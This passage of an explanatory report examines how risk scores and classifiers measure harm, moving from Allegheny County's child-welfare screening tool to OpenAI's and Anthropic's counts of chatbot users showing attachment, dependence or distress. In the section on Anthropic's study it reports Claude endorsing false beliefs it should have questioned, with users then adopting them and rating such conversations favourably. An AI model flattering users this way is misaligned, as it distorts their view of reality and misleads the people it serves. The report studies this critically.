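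This is fair evidence that the score picks up more than the agency's habits, but the associations are modest. They are also weaker for Black children, with an odds ratio for injury of 1.41, compared with 1.89 for other children. The cancer check failed for non-Black children, as those with a high-risk report had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer-related visit. Some of the association with injuries may therefore come from differences in health or hospital use.

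### Families who leave more records

Another objection is that the county knows more about families who depend on public services. A parent who uses a public mental health clinic leaves a record that the tool can search, while a parent who pays for private therapy probably doesn't. The tool also uses records that never expire, such as whether someone has ever been in the county jail. According to the ACLU, this applied to 65% of reports about Black households and 40% of reports about others.

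*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) recounts that the county's answer at community meetings was that the tool uses only data the county already collects and owns. This may reassure people worried about new surveillance, but critics consider the existing data unequal. The developers dropped records of welfare benefits from the second version, saying the data had changed, but the model still uses the local poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

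Allegheny County DHS (2019) also argues, in agreement with the ethicists it consulted, that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk would itself be an ethical problem. This is a reasonable defence of using records that improve the predictions, but a much weaker one for records that don't. When the ACLU team retrained the model without juvenile probation data, the area under the curve fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing the mental health data also made almost no difference, yet a mental health record for the alleged perpetrator could raise a child's score by up to three points.

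### Unequal flags for Black and white families

The ACLU team calculated that the county's rules would label 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Part of the problem is that only the highest score in each household is shown. In the audit's example, a caller reports concern about a five-year-old with a score of 5, but the family counts as high-risk because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18. This practice raises scores for everyone, but more for Black households, even compared with other households of the same size.

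The developers instead emphasise how much more likely flagged children were to be removed than unflagged children. Flagged children were 3.1 times as likely to be removed among Black children and 3.2 times as likely among other children, so the flag is about equally informative for both groups on this measure.

Both findings can be true, because a flag that is equally reliable for two groups can still produce more false alarms in one of them. Suppose a flag catches half the cases in each group, and half of those it flags are cases. If 20% of one group are cases, it wrongly flags 12.5% of that group's non-cases. If 10% of the other group are cases, it wrongly flags only 5.6%. Whether the difference is fair depends partly on whether the first group's children are in more danger or the agency has simply removed more of them, and data on removals can't distinguish the two.

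Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions workers made using the tool between 2016 and 2018 to a hypothetical rule based on the score alone, under which the county would investigate every child whose report scored 15 or more. The county later supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) re-ran the study in an *Extended Analysis*.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (percentage points) |
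|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Workers therefore prevented most of the disparity that the automatic rule would have produced, but the gap was hardly smaller than before the tool was introduced. Interviews suggest that workers limited the rule's effect partly by considering how past records related to the current complaint. One worker dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant.

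The corrected data also reversed the comparison between the score and the workers. The score alone was more accurate in the original analysis, at 51.0% against 46.5%, but less accurate in the new one, at 48.4% against 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is better. They also doubt that removal is a fair test of workers, who are mostly trying to judge whether a child is safe now.

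### How workers respond to wrong scores

A software fault let researchers study whether workers notice the tool's mistakes. For part of the time the first version was in use, some database searches wrongly returned zero, so staff saw miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from this period.

Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share investigated among the highest-risk reports rose from 58% to 71%. They also corrected some of its errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. They were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory investigations and 57%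 of those marked by mistake, though many of the reports marked by mistake probably had fairly high correct scores.

The correct score is only what the model would have calculated, so matching it does not prove that a decision was right. The workers also had advantages that others may lack: they had heard the allegation, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced hotline workers follow the score more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without it. As those senior workers leave, the county may lose some of its protection against errors.

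Workers can also ignore a correct score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

### A trial that measured harm to children

None of this shows whether children are safer. The county commissioned an evaluation from Stanford researchers, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which had to judge the accuracy of decisions by what happened next. It counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. By this standard, accuracy improved for children who were investigated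 and may have fallen slightly for those whose reports were dismissed.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool from the same developers in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see the score for a random set of households but not for the rest. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months, and the researchers tracked them through statewide hospital records.

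The researchers combined six types of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergencies, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, at about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Diagnoses of maltreatment itself were too rare to show an effect. The index result is promising, but it needs repeating because the researchers had chosen only the six outcomes in advance, not the method of combining them.

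The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Yet children whose reports they dismissed with the score available had fewer harm-related hospital visits later, which suggests the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. With the score, their notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation, in which case the flag's accuracy is a poor guide to the tool's value.

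In the trial, teams without access to the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. This gap largely disappeared when teams could see the score, but only 170 of the children were Black, too few for a confident estimate.

### Ranking chatbot users who have already come to attention

A chatbot company could likewise start with users who have asked for help cutting down, or whom a relative has reported, instead of scanning everyone's conversations. It could rank these users so that reviewers see the most worrying cases first. Harmful relationships should be much more common in this group, so even a mediocre classifier might be useful. A false alarm would also do less damage if it only moved someone up a queue they were already in.

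Reports about chatbot use would be difficult to get. In the Colorado county, three-quarters of reports came from people legally required to report suspected maltreatment, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. An adult who talks to a chatbot alone may have nobody who would report a concern.

The company would also need an outcome for its model to predict. The easiest outcomes to count, such as suspended accounts or referrals to a crisis line, depend on the company's own earlier decisions, much as removals of children from their homes depend on the county's. Heavy users could rank higher simply because they leave more text to search, just as families who rely on public services leave more records.

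How accurate a ranking must be depends on its use. *AI Mismatches* (2025) contrasts the screening tool with Hello Baby, another Allegheny County model, which helps match families with early support. Hello Baby can be useful with only moderate accuracy, but mistakes in child protection can separate a family or leave a child in danger. A company that used its ranking to decide whom to offer help first would be closer to the Hello Baby case.

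## OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts of users showing signs of trouble

OpenAI and Anthropic have run classifiers over their chatbots' ordinary traffic and published how often they found signs of trouble. Real cases are much rarer in this traffic than among the families Allegheny County scores, all of whom someone has already reported. The companies' counts are closer to numbers of flags than to numbers of people in trouble, though journalists often report them as the latter.

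### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT users show three kinds of signs of trouble in a given week, and what share of messages contain them. The table converts the user shares into numbers of people, as in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, using ChatGPT's total at the time of about 800 million weekly users. It converts the message shares into numbers of messages using the company's total of about 18 billion a week, which Gizmodo reported.

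| Sign | Share of weekly users | Users | Share of messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |

The suicide figure for messages is broader than the one for users, because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added together, since some users show more than one kind of sign.

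The two attachment figures suggest that the flags concentrate on particular people and are not just scattered errors. The average user sends about 22 messages a week, so if flags fell on messages at random, about 0.7% of users would receive at least one. OpenAI's figure is 0.15%, which means four or five flagged messages for each flagged user. Some of these users may really be attached to ChatGPT, but a novelist writing about a woman who loves a machine would also produce several flags in a row.

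A week is too short to judge someone's reliance on a chatbot well, because the weekly share does not distinguish one lonely evening from a habit of many months. It also leaves out whatever people do not type. Platformer cites a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Differences in age, period and definition explain much of the gap between that figure and OpenAI's 0.15%, but presumably many people who think about suicide never tell ChatGPT.

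### What OpenAI counts as emotional reliance

OpenAI works from written guides that it calls taxonomies. Each describes the signs of a sensitive conversation and the replies that ChatGPT should and should not give. The taxonomy for emotional reliance followed the company's earlier research, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). This taxonomy focuses on exclusive attachment that damages the rest of the user's life, which is close to what Nguyen and colleagues call overreliance.

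The published count seems looser than that. It covers users who show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", and a person can be strongly attached to a chatbot without neglecting anyone. In the company's example of emotional reliance, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people, which does not show whether they have stopped seeing friends. If the classifier flags remarks like this one, some of the 1.2 million are attached but not overreliant, even if it labels every message correctly.

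More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. When rating ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were not diagnosing users, and OpenAI's announcement includes no agreement figure for whether a user is emotionally reliant. Two people who chose between two equally common labels at random would agree half the time. Allowing for that, the clinicians' agreement was about 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Dutch child abuse panel reached 0.82 for inflicted injury and 0.07 for neglect.

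### From flagged users to real cases

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly because the conversations it is looking for are so rare. It expects the estimates to change as it refines its taxonomies and methods. It also accepts that some flags will be false alarms, but it did not publish its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had adjusted its figures for classifier errors. If it had not, the true rates could be much lower than the published ones, or higher.

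A standard correction converts a flagged share into a true rate. With sensitivity s, specificity c and true rate p, the flagged share f is the sum of correct and false flags, sp + (1 − c)(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI's attachment classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The true rate would then be 0.0005 / 0.899, or about 0.056%. Only a third of the 1.2 million flagged users, about 400,000, would be real cases. The other 800,000 would be false alarms, and the classifier would miss about 44,000 real cases.

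The next table repeats the calculation for other values, always with 0.15% of users flagged.

| Specificity | True rate if sensitivity is 90% | True rate if sensitivity is 50% | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.90% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 33% |
| 99.95% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.16% | 0.28% | 93% |
| 100% | 0.17% | 0.30% | 100% |

If 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least 99.85%. At that level, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and at any lower level there would be more false alarms than flags. For psychosis and mania, where the share is 0.07%, the minimum is 99.93%. OpenAI's classifiers must therefore be very specific by medical standards, but based on the published figures, anywhere from none to all of their flags could be correct.

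A classifier's sensitivity has almost no effect on the share of its flags that are correct, but it has a large effect on the estimated number of real cases. If a classifier raised no false alarms but caught only half of the real cases, the true rate would be 0.30%, twice the published figure.

Measuring specificity this precisely would take a lot of work. Among 10,000 users without the problem, a classifier with 99.90% specificity would wrongly flag about ten and one with 99.95% about five, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Having clinicians assess a random sample of flagged users would take less work. If a third of them were real cases, the company would know that the classifier had correctly flagged about 0.05% of all users, and only the number of missed cases would remain uncertain.

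### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, disclosed far more about their methods. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They rated each conversation for its potential to cause disempowerment, which they define as coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. They also rated four "amplifying factors", including attachment and dependency, that may make disempowerment more likely but are not disempowering in themselves.

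A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on every measure. The table gives the definitions of attachment and dependency, and the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

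| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines; self-worth does not depend on the AI | Habitual checking or discomfort without the AI | About 1 in 150 for each |
| Moderate | Strong attachment that substitutes for other relationships | Difficulty functioning and distress without the AI | About 1 in 450 to 500 for each |
| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | The user cannot function without the AI | 1 in 1,200 for attachment, 1 in 2,500 for dependency |

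The count depends heavily on which levels of severity are included. Severe attachment appears in about 0.08% of conversations, while moderate or severe attachment appears in about 0.3%, more than three times as many.

Both figures are shares of conversations, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of users. Someone who opens 20 conversations with Claude in a week has 20 chances of entering Anthropic's sample, so frequent users weigh more heavily in its rates. But a dependent user may show signs of dependence in only one of those 20. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see a pattern that developed over several.

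Their main measure also tracks the potential for harm, not harm itself. The most common severe form of disempowerment potential was distortion of the user's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations, often because Claude had endorsed a belief it should have questioned. To find out whether this potential had been realised, the researchers looked for signs such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. In 0.048% of conversations they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

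About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A company that ran a detector only on conversations about personal life would raise fewer false alarms for each case it found, because such cases are much more common there.

User feedback would be a poor guide to which conversations are harmful. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own, often with signs of regret.

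### How Anthropic checked its classifiers

To test the classifier, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven measures, which produced 350 ratings. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". Confusing mild with moderate also counts as a success under this measure, although the study's combined rates for moderate and severe depend on that distinction.

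Fifty conversations are also too few to test a classifier for something this rare. Even zero false alarms on 50 harmless conversations would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 6%, many times the share of conversations rated severe for attachment. The researchers also deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. This gave them enough serious cases to examine, but the results therefore do not show what share of flags would be right in ordinary traffic.

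Sharma and colleagues had only a handful of confirmed examples for the classifiers that look for actual disempowerment. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. This is a sound argument that the false alarm rate is low, since it cannot be much higher than the share of conversations flagged. But it does not show that most flags are right, because real cases may be just as rare as the errors.

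The researchers tested the small screening model on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. It discarded 12% of those that the larger model labelled moderate or severe on any measure. That loss is modest, but the figure excludes cases that both models would miss, because no person judged the discarded conversations. The screening model discarded 78% of conversations in the test and 93% in the main study, so the share of moderate or severe cases it discarded may have been different in the main study.

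Some of the classifier's mistakes are visible in the results. The authority projection measure was supposed to identify users who treat Claude as a superior. When the researchers grouped 539 of the conversations it flagged by the role the user gave Claude, they found that in the second most common group, users had cast Claude as their servant, for instance by making it call them "Master". Another group included 15 to 20 cases with lines such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in Claude's replies. The attachment measure has a similar problem with fiction. In one group of severely attached users, more than half explicitly described the relationship as real rather than role-play, but it is less clear whether the others were role-playing.

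Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more attachment or dependency also tended to have more disempowerment potential, which supports using attachment as a warning sign. However, the same model rated both from the same transcript, so a misreading of the user could raise both ratings.

### Calls for newer figures

OpenAI's estimates prompted requests for more data. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, called them a "great first step" but criticised the lack of comparison with earlier months, according to Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. In an essay reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler proposes regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* recounts his earlier warning that companies are more inclined to publish findings that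 reflect well on them. Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year.

Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It did not update the share of users showing each sign. Applying the old 0.15% to the new total would give 1.35 million users showing signs of attachment, but this assumes that neither ChatGPT nor its users had changed.

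*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, June 2026) quotes the Stanford psychiatrist Eric Lin, who wanted more data from the companies so that lawmakers could make better-informed decisions. California's companion chatbot law, in force since the start of 2026, calls for reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. These reports may eventually make some figures available more regularly.

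In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The groups studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them, so the pilot did not produce a new count of dependent users. Anthropic acknowledges that the results depend on how researchers word their questions, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Sharma and colleagues used an earlier version of the same tool, so their rates probably depend on wording too.

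### Tracking trends, testing models and judging individuals

Regular figures would be useful even if the classifier were inaccurate, because a company that used the same classifier every month would make similar errors each time. False alarms would still make changes look smaller than they were. With the assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99.9%, halving the number of real cases would reduce the flagged share only from 0.15% to 0.125%. Improving the specificity to 99.95% would reduce the share from 0.15% to 0.10% even if the number of real cases stayed the same. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones for this kind of reason. When a company replaces a classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same month's conversations to separate the effect of the new classifier from real changes among users.

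Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. The cause is unclear. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started to leave ratings. The increase also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it.

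Classifiers are more reliable when companies use them to test models, because companies can test every model on the same conversations and the base rate among users doesn't matter. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on difficult conversations. Between August and October 2025, the share of acceptable replies rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI has since included both tests in its safety checks for GPT-5.1.

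OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. They also depend on an automated grader. Clinicians found a smaller improvement in replies about emotional reliance, with 42% fewer undesired answers, although they compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o. Willison complained that OpenAI reveals very little about the tests' contents beyond the category names.

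The published counts are of little use for judging an individual. If a third of flags were correct, a flag might justify reminding the user to take a break, but it would be weak grounds for alerting someone else. OpenAI's figures do not establish that even a third are correct. The chance that a flag is correct would also differ from person to person. A flagged user who writes romantic fiction every night is less likely to be a real case than one who has told ChatGPT that they lost a job because of using it.

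Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. It suggests studying users as well as conversations. Sharma and colleagues also recommend interviewing users, which would let researchers check a flag against something other than the transcript.

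## Hours of use and emotional language compared with what users report

In spring 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared how long people used ChatGPT and how emotionally they talked to it with users' own accounts of their feelings and habits. Any chatbot company can collect these two signals. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of ordinary ChatGPT traffic and a 28-day randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in more detail.

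The two studies can show whether the signals correlate with users' answers, but they cannot provide sensitivity, specificity or positive predictive value because neither set a score above which a user counted as dependent.

### Twenty-five classifiers for emotional cues

OpenAI's researchers built 25 classifiers called EmoClassifiers. Each is a written question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers run first and check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and language about self-worth. Twenty narrower ones check for specific cues, and each runs only if a broad classifier linked to it gives a positive result. Twelve of these examine the user's messages, for instance for signs that the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions or is distressed when it is unavailable. Six examine the chatbot's messages for cues such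 as pet names, and two examine an exchange between user and chatbot.

Running the broad classifiers first saves a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion, but the narrow classifiers never run on conversations that the broad ones wrongly pass over. The model is also instructed to disregard fictional stories that users want help writing. That should prevent false alarms about novelists, but it could miss users whose dependence takes the form of fiction.

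Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but give no error rates. They present the results as descriptive statistics about ChatGPT use, not as precise judgements of single interactions.

### Heavy users and their survey answers

In the platform study, researchers ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they took the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, added those not already included to a heavy-use group, and followed them from then on. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

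Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than other users, in some cases more than twice as often. But a small minority of heavy users produced most of the emotional cues. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

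The researchers also offered both groups an 11-question survey and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of each group called it a friend. A company that flagged people for heavy use alone would therefore have flagged many who reported ordinary feelings about ChatGPT.

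The survey may understate the difference between heavy users and others. It appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, and people chose whether to answer. One day of very heavy use was enough to put someone in the heavy-use group, so the group probably included people who didn't usually use ChatGPT heavily.

The researchers had both survey answers and enough English conversations to analyse for about 400 people. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, expressed more affection and sought more support. This is the most direct evidence in either study that emotional language reflects what users report. But calling a chatbot a friend is a sign of attachment, which need not be harmful. All of them also came from the heavy-use group, so the result does not show how well the classifiers would work among ordinary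 users.

### The 28-day trial

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 American adults in their trial, of whom 981 completed it. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for finishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

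By the end of the study, the heaviest tenth of users reported more dependence and problematic use on average than at the start, and less contact with other people. The table shows how each outcome varied with daily use across all participants, after adjusting for their earlier scores. A standard deviation measures how much people differ, and the last column shows the model's typical error when predicting one person's score.

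| Outcome | Scale | Difference for one standard deviation more daily use | Typical error for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | +0.03 | 0.40 |
| Contact with other people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | +0.11 | 0.57 |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | +0.04 | 0.25 |

The paper's figures are probably less certain than they appear. The regression table lists 981 participants but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which suggests that the calculation included each person five times. The link between time and dependence is strong enough to remain after correcting for this. The link between time and loneliness is less robust, and it disappears in a further model that also adjusts for participants' traits and their earlier scores on all four outcomes.

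Even the heavy users in this trial also spent fairly little time with ChatGPT. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours.

Time spent is itself hard to measure. For text conversations, the researchers counted the whole gap between two messages as use if it lasted less than a minute, and otherwise counted 15 seconds. Someone who spent ten minutes writing a long personal message would therefore be recorded as spending 15 seconds. A company that relied on message times alone would also struggle to tell a slow writer from someone who had left.

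### Why a group average does not identify a person

The average for the heaviest tenth of users can rise because everyone in it became slightly more dependent or because a few people became much more so. Either way, we can't tell from the average which of them is in trouble. Time spent also adds little to a prediction about one person. In the table, the typical error for dependence is about five times the difference associated with a standard deviation of extra use.

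Phang and colleagues report that time spent correlates most strongly with a fall in contact with other people, at 0.22 on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation. Suppose a service with 1,000 users had the same correlation, and both measures followed a bell curve. Flagging the 100 heaviest users would find about 18 of the 100 people whose contact with others had fallen most, and the other 82 users would be flagged wrongly. Flagging 100 users at random would find about ten.

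Participants' own earlier answers were much better predictors. Someone who scored one point higher on dependence after the first week scored about 0.76 points higher at the end. Some of this agreement comes from giving the same person the same questionnaire twice, but the result still suggests that a company could learn more by asking users a few questions than by tracking their hours of use.

Participants who began the trial lonelier or used ChatGPT more triggered the classifiers for emotional language more often. But Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern among people who began with higher dependence or more problematic use, the two measures closest to a harmful relationship with a chatbot. This is not conclusive, because few participants had high scores to begin with. The average after one week was 1.45 out of 5 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use.

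The topics of conversation also suggest that emotional language is a poor sign of dependence. At average levels of use, people assigned to personal topics ended up slightly less dependent than those who chose their own. Extra time was associated with a larger rise in dependence among people assigned to impersonal topics. Fang and colleagues describe a "technology-dependent" pattern in which users trust the chatbot and constantly turn to it for advice, explanations and ideas, with little emotion on either side. They derived each feature of this pattern separately, so the features may not all occur in the same person. But a detector that looks for affection and loneliness would miss any users who do fit the pattern.

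### Long use as a result of loneliness

Loneliness can lead people to use a chatbot more, and using it more can leave them with less time for others. The trial's results are compatible with both. Participants who had less contact with other people at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more, with a correlation of 0.09. Those who used it more lost more contact over the month, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's initial level of contact.

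That still does not prove that the extra use caused the loss. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to use the chatbot. A breakup in the second week could have both increased someone's use and reduced their social life. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain changes in the sample as a whole.

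Voice use shows how a signal can reflect who chooses a feature. In an earlier analysis of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, voice conversations triggered most classifiers for emotional cues three to ten times as often as text conversations. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the difference did not reappear, and text users showed the most emotional cues overall. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

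If lonely people use chatbots more, long hours could help a company find them even if the hours do no harm. Whether the hours cause loneliness matters more when the company decides how to respond. If they do, a time limit might help, but if a user turns to the chatbot because nobody else is available, a limit may only take away some comfort.

Research on video games is another reason to be cautious about treating hours of use as a sign of harm. Fang and colleagues cite a study in which intensely involved players had better psychological and social outcomes than lonely players who played more casually.

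### False alarms in long conversations

In the trial, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as triggering a narrow classifier if any one message did. Longer conversations are therefore more likely to be falsely flagged, just as users who send more messages are. At the 99.9% per-message specificity used in the earlier example, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has a 2% chance of a false flag, and one of 200 has an 18% chance.

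The heaviest users in the trial also tended to have longer conversations, so the rule can create a link between heavy use and emotional language where none exists. This problem mainly affects the trial, because in the platform study the model gave one answer for each whole conversation.

The researchers propose a correction. If a classifier fires on m of the N messages in a conversation, they calculate the chance that a random sample of K messages would include at least one that fired:

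adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K).

C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. For a conversation of 200 messages and a sample size of 10, the score falls from 1 to 0.05 if the classifier fired once, and to about 0.66 if it fired 20 times. Conversations with fewer than K messages keep their original score of 0 or 1.

With this correction, heavy users still triggered the classifiers more, but the gap narrowed because the heaviest users' scores fell. The counting rule therefore doesn't fully explain the link between use and emotional language. The correction would be less suitable for flagging individuals, because it treats a single accurate hit like a single error. A user who mentions once in 200 messages that they have stopped seeing their friends would score 0.05, although that message may be the most important in the conversation.

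### What the questionnaires ask

All these comparisons treat users' answers as the reference standard, so the content of the questions matters. The trial's dependence scale has five statements, adapted from a questionnaire about dependence on other people. The problematic-use scale has 11, written with ChatGPT in mind. Participants rated how far they agreed with each statement, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table paraphrases some of the statements and gives what agreement with each would most naturally indicate.

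| Statement | Scale | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| I feel an unbearable emptiness when the chatbot becomes distant | Dependence | Attachment |
| I always need the chatbot to be available | Dependence | Overreliance, or frequent practical use |
| I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot | Dependence | Overreliance |
| I use the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety | Problematic use | Emotional reliance |
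| I spend more and more time on the chatbot | Problematic use | Growing use |
| I have tried to cut down and failed | Problematic use | Overreliance |
| I have lost interest in things I used to enjoy | Problematic use | Harm |
| I lose sleep because I use the chatbot too much | Problematic use | Harm |

An average over such different statements is hard to interpret, because someone who is losing sleep can have the same score as someone who simply uses the chatbot more each week to calm their nerves. Some items also measure the amount of use directly, so part of the correlation between time and problematic use comes from how the scale is constructed.

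Self-reports can also be unreliable. One statement concerns whether people have deceived family, friends or therapists about how much they use the chatbot, and those who have may not admit it to a researcher either.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) compared the dependence scales with a direct question. They asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots, and 74 agreed. Yet on each scale, the overall scores of these 74 fell on the "disagree" side. Their median response to the statement that they were emotionally dependent was the lowest possible, the same as for the other participants.

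They did differ from the others on some items. On a four-point scale, their median rating for becoming fully absorbed when using a chatbot was 3, compared with 1 for the others. They were also more likely to say they always needed chatbots to be available.

The scales may miss real dependence, or these young adults may have meant a different kind of dependence. Their written answers support the second explanation. They described turning to a chatbot first for almost any question, letting it do their coursework or make their decisions, and feeling their skills decline as a result. One had relied on it completely to pass a maths class. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Their low scores on the emotional scales may therefore be accurate, even though they had good reason to call themselves dependent. A few did describe something closer to emotional overreliance, including one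 who felt unable to recover from strong anxiety without talking to a chatbot.

The study also compared several ways of measuring use. The table gives their correlations with how strongly participants considered themselves dependent.

| Measure of use | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How often the person uses chatbots | 0.53 |
| How much their use has changed over time | 0.35 |
| How long ago they started | 0.21 |
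| How long a typical session lasts | 0.17 |

Users who described themselves as dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, compared with several times a week for other users. Laws in California and New York require companion chatbots to show users a reminder after three hours of use. Milton and colleagues suggest that lawmakers also consider frequency, but they don't think their results are enough to justify changing the law. Their participants mostly used general-purpose assistants, while the laws cover companion chatbots, where a single long session may mean something different.

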